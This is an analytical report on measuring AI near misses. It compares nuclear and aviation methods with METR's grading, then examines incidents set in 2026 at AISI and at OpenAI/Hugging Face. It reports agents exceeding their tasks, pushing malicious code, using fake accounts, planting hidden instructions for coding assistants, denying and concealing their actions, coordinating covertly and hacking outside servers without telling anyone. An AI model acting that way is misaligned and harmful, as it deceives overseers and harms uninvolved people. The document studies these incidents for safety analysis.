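Suppose there is also a 2% chance that one shared cause defeats all three barriers, such as an engineer putting the system into a test mode that turns off the monitor, the filter and the request for review. In the other 98% of cases the barriers work as before. The probability of harm becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, which is 21 times the earlier 0.001.

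Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause. Halving the failure probability of every barrier would reduce the total only from 0.021 to 0.020, while halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to 0.011. A fourth barrier would hardly help if the test mode turned it off too.

Dependence can also be partial. If the reviewer trusts the monitor and approves 80% of the attempts the monitor misses, the product is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.004. Multiplying failure rates measured separately for each barrier would give 0.001, a quarter of the correct figure. The calculation should use each barrier's probability of failing given that the earlier ones have failed.

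The NRC's list contains many real shared causes. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked from the water-treatment equipment and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps. If each pump had an independent one-in-100 chance of failing (an invented figure), all three would fail together once in a million attempts. The NRC gave the event a 3% probability of core damage.

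The worst case of a shared cause was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer was using a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to some electrical cables. One of the reactors lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, and the crew had to cool it with pumps meant for other purposes. The NRC's figure for this event is 40%.

Barriers may also fail together because something outside the plant hits them all. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, give the example of Fukushima Daini, near the plant that melted down in 2011. The same earthquake and tsunami left Daini with only one of its four outside power lines. That line and outstanding work by the operators prevented core damage.

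### Why the scores do not add up to an accident rate

One way to estimate how many accidents to expect is to add up the probabilities of harm from each near miss. Two contractors, J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka, did this in the programme's first report. They searched about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, of which 52 were significant. They used the probabilities to estimate 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one every two to six years.

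In *Board Notification*, the NRC official Purple (1982) told the boards that decide on reactor licences that the estimate was "much higher than past studies" and was not the NRC's own position. Purple added that changes the NRC had already ordered should remove about 85% of the risk. According to a preface to the report, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the estimate.

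Another invented example shows one reason such a sum can be too high. A plant loses outside power once every ten years, and its only backup generator is broken 1% of the time. The core is damaged only when both happen at once. Over 1,000 years, the expected number of power cuts is 100, and the generator would be broken during one of them on average, so the true expected number of accidents is one.

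An analyst who scores every power cut gives each a 0.01 probability of an accident, and the 100 scores add up to one. She also scores the periods when the generator was broken. These periods total ten years, and a power cut happens every ten years, so their scores also add up to one. Her total is then two accidents, because she has counted the same danger twice. If the expected accident does happen and she scores it as a certainty, as the NRC did with Three Mile Island, the total rises to about three.

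Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, show mathematically that the simple sum overestimates the rate, and propose a method that also uses information about the safety systems that worked. Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens had already suggested alternatives, as had Bier (1993) in *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data*. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* (1998), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared these methods with the simple sum on precursors from 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true rate, so the paper could compare the estimates only with each other.

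Other errors make the total too low, because analysts can't add up events that they never hear about or don't know how to score. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked detail. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the commission's models had failed to capture 30% of the US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Dividing the total by two or three is therefore not enough to correct it.

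A large change may still be visible in the sums. For 1980 and 1981, analysts using the same selection criteria estimated 0.16 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, far below the earlier figure even if Three Mile Island is left out of it. Over a longer period, Wheatley and colleagues find a roughly 100-fold drop after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to improvements that followed the accident. But the NRC later changed its models and selection rules so often that Sattison warns against inferring an overall trend from its reports.

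For AI, the number of reported incidents depends even more on who is looking for them. If two teams report the same weakness, one after an agent exploits it and the other after an audit, adding their scores may count one danger twice. The scores can help decide which incident to investigate first, but their sum is not a forecast.

### A quicker method from aviation

An airline can't build an event tree for every report its crews send in. Between 2007 and 2010, the Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group developed a much faster method, the event risk classification. The assessor answers two questions. If this event had turned into an accident, what would the most credible accident have been? And how effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident? The two answers determine the event's risk class.

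Nisula (2010), in a presentation for the working group, uses a fire in an aircraft lavatory to explain barriers. The first barrier is the ban on smoking there. The others are the smoke detector, the fire-resistant waste container, the fire extinguisher and cabin materials that don't give off poisonous fumes. If a passenger ignores the ban and drops a lit cigarette that sets fire to paper in the container, the most credible accident is perhaps a cabin fire with many deaths. If the other four barriers were in good order, the assessor would rate them as effective and the event as a fairly low risk. If the detector was broken and the container was cracked, she would rate the risk much higher, even if the paper burned out by itself in both cases.

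The assessor does not have to estimate how often passengers smoke in lavatories. ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021), training material from the UN's aviation agency, says that the classification covers only "this one event" and not all similar events. ARMS has a separate method for assessing the risk of a continuing problem. Asking only about a past event makes the assessor's job easier, because she knows the circumstances and has to imagine only the rest. It also keeps her from confusing a counterfactual with a forecast, as people do when they imagine the GPT-2 bug in a much stronger system.

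The method is quick because it replaces probabilities with judgement, but two assessors may disagree about which accident is the most credible. The European scheme described earlier leaves less room for disagreement because it has a fixed list of accidents and bases the potential loss of life partly on the size of the aircraft (EASA, *The common European risk classification scheme*, 2020). An AI incident has no equivalent of an aircraft's number of seats from which to estimate that loss.

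Although the assessor doesn't multiply probabilities, she can still wrongly treat barriers as independent. If the crew have to operate the lavatory's fire extinguisher by hand, they will use it only once they know about the fire. A broken detector therefore makes the extinguisher less useful too, and an assessor who counts the two as independent barriers will think the aircraft was safer than it was.

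ICAO considers it reasonable to add up event scores to monitor an airline's safety performance. This is compatible with the criticism of the NRC's early sums. An airline can't use a total that double-counts some dangers to estimate how many crashes to expect, but it can still use the total to detect that its safety is getting worse, provided it keeps scoring events the same way.

### METR's scale for AI agents

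*Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is one of the few attempts to grade real AI incidents by severity. It describes 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, drew the cases mostly from its own tests and AI companies' published reports. It grades each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions).

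The grades for overreach and deception each have four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task, through getting round routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation or attempted shutdown. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the cases within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the cases come from the published safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 itself, so human graders should probably check at least those.

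Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent never effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case "if applied".

ARMS assessors judge the barriers that were in place, whereas METR grades the barriers that people would have needed. A case in METR's lowest tiers can therefore have come closer to harm than one in a higher tier. Suppose one company lets an agent delete files and never reads its logs. Another company's agent tries to hide what it is doing, but a security team reviews every action within a minute. The second agent behaved worse and would get the higher grades, but the first company was in more danger because it had nothing in place to stop its agent from deleting its files.

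To turn METR's grades into a conditional probability of harm, an investigator would need to know how often the necessary oversight was in place. If routine monitoring would have caught an agent but the company monitors only half of its agents, chosen at random, that barrier has a failure probability of at least 0.5. She would also need to specify the harm, because the grades do not measure deaths, money or any other loss. METR's chart does mark the cases that came close in severity to what an agent would need for a minimal "rogue deployment", which roughly means that it keeps running outside its owners' control. METR says agents still seemed far from able to sustain such a deployment against a determined effort to shut it down.

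This is a reasonable compromise because METR often knows little about a case. It can judge what an agent did from a transcript or a short published account, but it would have to guess at the company's other defences. The grades are useful for comparing agents' behaviour and show which kinds of oversight are worth having, but they do not measure how close an incident came to disaster.

### What AI lacks

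The three methods require different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | Result | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| NRC precursor analysis | Probability of core damage | A map of the paths to an accident, failure rates for each barrier, and plants that change slowly |
| ARMS event risk classification | Risk class for one event | Agreed types of accident, and experience of how well each barrier works |
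| METR's grading | One tier for overreach and one for deception | A record of what the agent did, and knowledge of what each kind of oversight would catch |

The NRC's method can't be applied to most AI incidents. Wheatley and colleagues describe the risk model of a single Swiss nuclear plant, which contains 21,730 basic events, such as component failures and human errors, and 350 groups of components that could fail from a common cause. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that AI lacks both the historical data and the blueprint for such a model. Developers fit an AI model's internal structure to data instead of designing it part by part, so they can't list its components and look up how often each one fails.

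A developer can measure some failure rates by testing. She might plant harmful actions among an agent's ordinary ones and count how many the monitor misses. But low failure rates take many tests to establish. If a monitor catches every harmful action in *n* independent tests, she can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. She therefore needs about 60 tests without a miss to show a rate below 5%, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. The planted actions must also resemble the ones that a real agent would attempt.

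These measurements soon go out of date because AI companies replace their models every few months, and a monitor that catches 95% of one model's harmful actions may do worse with the next. Nuclear plants, by contrast, may use the same design of diesel generator for decades, and failures at one plant are informative about another. Sattison describes a similar problem in the nuclear programme. If a risk model is too specific to one plant, there are too few failures to learn from, but if it is too general, its results are of little use for any particular plant. Someone investigating an AI near miss has much less data and faces the same choice, between pooling data from many AI models and using only data from the latest one.

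Independence is even harder to justify for AI agents. An agent that breaks one rule may also try to hide it, whereas bypassing a relief valve doesn't make a generator fail. Agents tried to hide what they had done in more than half of METR's cases, but METR chose the cases partly because they were interesting, so the true proportion may be quite different. If a company monitors an agent with a copy of the same model, the two may also share a blind spot. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. In the invented customer-records example, neglecting the shared cause made the risk look 21 times smaller than it was.

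The analyst also needs to know which accidents are possible. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the classical methods work when engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. That is a poor assumption for language models, which people use in many settings, whose reasoning is opaque, and which can fail in ways that hide the error. The ARMS method has the same problem, because an assessor can't easily name the most credible accident without an agreed list of possible accidents. The NRC's models have also missed precursors, but Sattison points out that an event that fits no event tree can reveal a gap in the model.

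AI investigators can still use parts of the nuclear method. They can draw the event tree, mark what failed, and record which probabilities come from tests and which are guesses. They can then vary the guesses, starting with the chance of a shared cause, and see how much the answer changes. In the customer records example, an investigator who knew only that this chance was between zero and 5% would have to report a probability of harm between 0.1% and about 5%. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation of the nuclear methods to AI that, for this reason, gives broad bands of risk and records the assumptions behind them.

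## The UK AI Security Institute's test incident, its worse versions and its reruns

On the morning of 28 July 2026, a security alert at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI, a government body that tests AI models, was running a routine test of how well several of them could hack. Within minutes, staff began reading the agent's activity log and found that it had been trying to get malicious code into real software. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* describes four days of attempts against real people and organisations, but investigators found no resulting harm.

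### What the agents did

The test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into to find a hidden piece of data. AISI ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in total. To see the most the models could do, it deliberately gave them access to the open internet and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. By contrast, in three other incidents, which the AI company Anthropic reported on 30 July, its Claude models got online because of a misconfigured test, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

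In 10 of the 122 runs, agents did things to outsiders that nobody had approved. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the 19 belong to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words connected with its task, and found a project unrelated to the test. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, covers 34.5 hours of the agent's activity. The agent proposed a change to the project's code that contained malicious software, then used a second account to pose as another person who had reviewed and approved the change. It also used invented names to email the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

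When a user publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used its second account to vouch for the denial. A summary of its reasoning includes a plan to post the second message a few minutes later so that it would look independent. The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them appear harmless. A maintainer rejected the change.

The agent did get into one outside system. A member of the public who suspected that the agent's code was malicious ran it in an isolated container, a sealed-off space on a computer, and the agent briefly had full control inside it. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent inspected its surroundings, tried to keep its access and watched for GitHub login details. It recovered nothing, and AISI found no evidence that it had reached anything outside the container.

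### How many runs went wrong

Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in the same run, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models took no unsanctioned action in their 44 combined runs.

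The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used these. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the nine Mythos 5 agents acted only because they came across an earlier agent's messages. Then only five started on their own. If the runs had been independent, nine out of 43 would be consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%, and one out of 35 with a rate of about 0.5% to 15%. Because they were not, the true uncertainty is wider than those ranges.

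A number of the runs also had a cause in common. AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI does not think this is the full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

Internet access and the lack of filters made the attacks on real targets possible, but the model made a large difference to whether they happened. The other five models in the same test did not attack real targets, although some of them may simply have been less capable. Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions, which gives too little weight to the differences between models.

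### What stood in the way

Several things limited the harm, and some of them were much more deliberate than others.

| What limited the harm | Designed barrier or luck |
|---|---|
| A maintainer read the proposed change and refused it | A designed barrier, since projects review changes partly to keep out bad code, but it belonged to the project and not to AISI |
| A user warned publicly that the change contained malware | Mostly luck, because nobody had the job of checking |
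| The person who ran the code isolated it first | A sensible precaution on that person's part, but luck from AISI's point of view |
| AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert | A designed barrier that worked partly by luck |
| AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert | A designed barrier |
| The agent picked a project that few people seem to have downloaded | Luck |

The alert is the hardest to classify. AISI had set up its monitoring to protect its own systems in general, not to watch what agents did during a test. It noticed this agent only because the agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. An agent that attacked the same project without Tor might not have set off an alert. The alert resembles the coincidence that stopped most of the Bangladesh Bank theft.

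AISI had also isolated the test machines from the rest of its systems. That barrier does not belong in the table because no agent tried to break through it, so the incident provides no evidence of how strong it is.

AISI ran the test without some of the usual barriers. It had turned off the filters, and no person or program was watching the agents as they worked. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were not allowed to do online. AISI had accepted these risks with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

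### If the maintainer had approved the change

The smallest change that would have made the event worse is the maintainer accepting the code. Only one person had to decide differently, and the agent spent many hours trying to get that decision. The malicious code would then have reached people who installed the software. Security experts call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through a product they already trust.

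This project seems to have been tiny, although the phrase suggests thousands of victims. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of the incident, reports that the agent concluded the maintainer was not a real person partly because each release had only two or three downloads. Some users may have obtained the code in other ways, but the credible outcome is a few compromised computers. One of those might have belonged to someone who could change more important software, but that would be a further step, and there is no evidence about how likely it was.

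An analyst also has to allow for people's reactions. Others could still have read the public warning, and the maintainer could have had second thoughts and removed the code. If the alert had still gone off, AISI would have shut the agent down within the hour, and the malicious code would probably have been much less dangerous without an agent to use it. The amount of harm would have depended largely on whether anyone installed the software in the meantime.

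### If the code had run without isolation

The second worse version has the best evidence of the three, because the malicious code did run and the agent did look for login details. If this had happened on someone's everyday computer, the agent might have had access to that person's files and accounts.

It makes little sense to imagine the same person running the code without isolating it, because they isolated it on suspicion that it was malicious. A more natural version has a trusting user who sees the bug report and wants to help. The agent had written for such a reader, presenting its code as a routine step in reproducing the bug. Nobody knows how many people read the report, or how many of them would have followed the instructions without thinking.

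There is also no evidence of what the agent would have done with a stolen login. It might have used the login to approve its own change to the project, or discovered that the computer was unrelated to its task and gone elsewhere.

### If the alert had not gone off

Without the alert, the agent would probably have carried on. After the public warning, it had considered using a new identity to continue, and it had left messages that other agents could use. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone at AISI noticed, and without the alert they could have continued until the team read the records of the runs.

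But a missing alert hurts nobody by itself. Someone would still have had to accept the code or run it, so Lin and colleagues' step-by-step search could easily discard this change. The most serious credible outcome needs two changes: a victim falls for the deception, and nobody at AISI notices for days.

A purpose-built monitor might not have removed this danger. Järviniemi and colleagues report that when Anthropic analysed another incident involving Mythos 5, it concluded that its own monitor, which reviews records after the event, would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour. The model's reasoning gave a false justification for its actions. This would have misled the monitor, which relied on the model's account of itself and so was not independent of the model.

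### Was the margin narrow?

AISI judged that "in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The verdict is right about the code that ran in the container. Nearly everything the agent needed had happened, and one person's precaution kept the code off a real computer. Anyone using the aviation method would probably name the theft of a developer's login details as the most credible accident and find that very little had remained to prevent it.

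There is much less evidence about the maintainer's decision, since a single refusal can't establish how often maintainers in that position would refuse. If they approved such changes 90% of the time, there would still be a one-in-ten chance of a refusal like the one in July. Even three independent refusals would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an approval rate as high as 63%. This maintainer may have come close to approving the change, or may have been careful enough that they would never have accepted it.

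The fact that the barrier was human doesn't show that it was weak. A careful reviewer can be more reliable than an automatic filter, and AISI had switched off a technical barrier, the filters against hacking. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates doesn't give a usable estimate of the risk either, because nobody knows the rates and the agent was trying to influence several people's judgement at once. Each fake endorsement was meant to weaken both the maintainer's doubts and the effect of the public warning.

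The part of the verdict about "a more capable agent" may well be correct, but it is a forecast and is little evidence of how close Mythos 5 came in July. On the available evidence, the incident was a near miss for the takeover of one person's computer. It may also have been a near miss for the handful of people who used the software, but there is no good evidence that it was a near miss for a large-scale attack.

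### Running the event again

A rerun means running an AI model again in a reconstruction of an incident, with one or more conditions changed. Investigators can do this many times, each time restoring something close to the model's situation at a chosen moment and letting it continue from there. Nobody can do the same with Hurricane Irma to see how often it would hit Miami.

AISI (2026) published the results of its reruns on 23 October under the title *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi and colleagues, who give the details, wanted to know whether the agent attacked because it was mistaken about its target. During the incident it had called the maintainers "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI had said in August that it was unsure how far the agent believed the situation was fictional.

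A model can only take in a limited amount of text, so when the record of a long task exceeds that limit, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, each stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

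They let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI model, with no internet access, made up realistic responses to its actions. Separately, they gave the model each summary and asked it direct questions, such as whether attacking would harm a real person. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

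Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall as the researchers added clarifications, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 of them. With about four clarifications, it became more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it still went on attacking in the same circumstances.

The model attacked in all 25 runs, so we can be 95% confident that the true attack rate in this set-up is at least 89%. The researchers counted a run as an attack even if the model only prepared a harmful action. Even so, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not stop it.

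An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section stating that the maintainers were out of scope and that the agent must not attack them, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs (12%). The researchers point out that in an ordinary test, such an order would come from the user or the developer's instructions, not from the model's own summary. The model might take the order more seriously from those sources.

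These results bear on the upward counterfactual that the incident would not have happened if AISI had told its agents that the people on GitHub were real. For Mythos 5, that information alone seems to have done almost nothing to prevent the attacks, while a direct order would probably have prevented most but not all of them. However, every rerun began after the agent had started acting against the maintainer, and a model that learned the same facts before settling on a plan might have behaved better.

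### Why the model kept attacking

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons. A common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes what it is meant to prove. Some answers treated clocks showing 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although it was 2026 at the time.

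The researchers listed clearly invalid reasons and counted how often each model gave them. All the invalid reasons they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model, including less capable ones from the same company, so a general lack of ability does not explain this well.

The agent also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, check whether new evidence could account for this. In 18 of the 25 runs, Opus 5 judged that what the agent had seen counted against a link between the maintainer and the test, and it found evidence for a link in only one.

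Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect, since they know little about how Anthropic trained the model. The pattern itself is better established, and it makes the incident more worrying than a simple case of mistaken identity, which better information would have corrected.

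Other models had a milder version of the problem. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

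### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

Rerunning a single event may show only how a model behaves in that event. The researchers therefore built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target. In each one, the model started from a summary of many failed attempts, as the agent in July had done. The researchers recorded whether it targeted an outsider and how far it got. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

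| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
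| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 60% for Mythos 5 comes from runs with the filters off, in scenarios the researchers designed to resemble the conditions that led to the incident, so it does not estimate how often the model would attack strangers in ordinary use. It does show that the July attack did not depend on one unusual GitHub project. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit the text limit before they were due to end.

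AISI has already used the scenarios to test a model before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new model attacked more often than its predecessors. Studying the near miss therefore had a practical benefit, because the event that exposed the problem in one model became a test for the next. An insurer who imagines a worse hurricane gets no equivalent benefit.

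The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to identify the exercise as a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore cannot tell whether the newer models have improved or have become better at recognising such tests.

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as AISI, examining the main record of the attack in detail and then the other eight runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Their agreement about Mythos 5 is slightly weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because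 they studied the same records and discussed their results with each other as they worked. Anthropic also has an interest in better training being the explanation.

### What reruns cannot establish

A rerun can exaggerate the danger if the model concludes that its surroundings are fake, because it may then attack more freely than it would in the real world. The rerun can also understate the danger, since a model that concludes someone is testing its alignment may behave better than usual. In 89% of the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the July incident. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models.

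Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat runs in which a model calls its surroundings fake as important evidence of bad behaviour. This seems right for models like Mythos 5, which in July described real people as simulated and attacked them anyway. Its statements about what was real depended more on the needs of the task than on the evidence. The recommendation is less convincing for GPT-6 Astra, which was correct that the responses were fabricated.

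The reconstruction is also imperfect because the model restarts from an edited summary rather than the full record, and another model invents what happens next. In AISI's reruns, Claude Opus 5 simulated the outside world and classified the results, although it was also one of the models being tested. Human graders could check a sample of its classifications, but it is harder to check whether its simulation of the internet left out something that would have changed an agent's behaviour.

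Reruns also need the original model. AISI could study Mythos 5 in October because Anthropic still gave it access, with the filters off and the model's full reasoning visible. Once a company withdraws a model, outside investigators can no longer rerun its incidents. They can test its successor, but that doesn't show how the original would behave. An agreement to preserve any model involved in a serious incident, at least until investigators finish, would solve much of this problem.

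METR has proposed that investigators of AI incidents ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. This is a downward counterfactual about an agent's conduct, and reruns are well suited to testing it. For example, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 simulated runs, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was that practical obstacles stood in the way. An investigator could remove those obstacles and run the simulation again. A model that had stopped because the attack would be harmful ought to do better in the same test, and if it did not, nobody should trust the reasons it gives. AISI is sharing its records and access with METR for an independent review.

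But a rerun tests only the agent. Another AI model played the people in AISI's simulations, so an agent's success in persuading a simulated reviewer to approve its code is no evidence of how the real maintainer would have responded. Of the three worse versions of the July incident, reruns help most with the one in which the alert never goes off, because they show that Mythos 5 would very likely have kept attacking. They can't be used to estimate how often a maintainer would approve the code or a stranger would run it without protection, and how close the incident came to harm depends on those probabilities.

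Investigators may be able to get some of that information more simply by asking the maintainer what made the code look suspicious, how long it took to notice, and whether the public warning came first. The margin was wider than AISI suggests if the maintainer reads every line of every change, but very narrow if the warning arrived when the maintainer was about to approve the code.

By 1 October, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. These barriers would make all three worse versions less likely, whatever the maintainer might have done.

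## The Hugging Face attack and the dispute over how close it came to catastrophe

About two weeks before the alert at AISI, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The attack did real damage, and people still disagree about how close it came to catastrophe. Some see it as an early stage of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people and keep it, while others see it as a hacking test with poor containment.

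Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report from OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described what the three researchers had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.

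### What happened

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were each supposed to work alone and without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborative. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

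Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a message board inside a service the agents used to download software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up projects, gave each other assignments and vetoed each other's plans. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but only a handful considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

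| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the same service |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to that run, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers the intrusion and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
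| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role publicly |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it even contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

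### A real harm and a near miss

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main groups of computers, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators. Although the attack did actual harm to Hugging Face, it can still be a near miss for something worse, just as the Gorkha earthquake killed thousands but was a near miss for mass deaths in schools.

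One such outcome is the destruction of Hugging Face's systems. An agent obtained a key that could restart or delete working machines but decided against doing either, citing "huge ethical risks", though it kept using stolen credentials for other things. The agent's own restraint was the barrier, and it looks weak because Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. But the agents also had a practical reason to leave the machines alone, since they wanted information from them.

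Another possible outcome is a lasting foothold inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. The response was fairly quick for a human team, but much of the intrusion happened after the alert.

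If those agents had worked more quietly, they might have kept their access for longer, but there is little evidence that they were trying to gain a foothold. At 17:34, three minutes before staff started shutting them down, an agent solved the hacking task it had been given. OpenAI does not report that any agent tried to copy a model or start new agents of its own. The event was a near miss in the sense that the agents had much of the access they would have needed for a foothold.

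The attack on Hugging Face was also a worse version of an earlier near miss. In June, agents had taken over an internal service and used it as a message board, but nobody outside OpenAI was harmed. An analyst reviewing that episode on 6 July could easily have asked what would happen if the agents reached another company, since agents in a training run in May had already used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. But the tests resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI says that the people responsible for its response did not grasp the significance of the message board.

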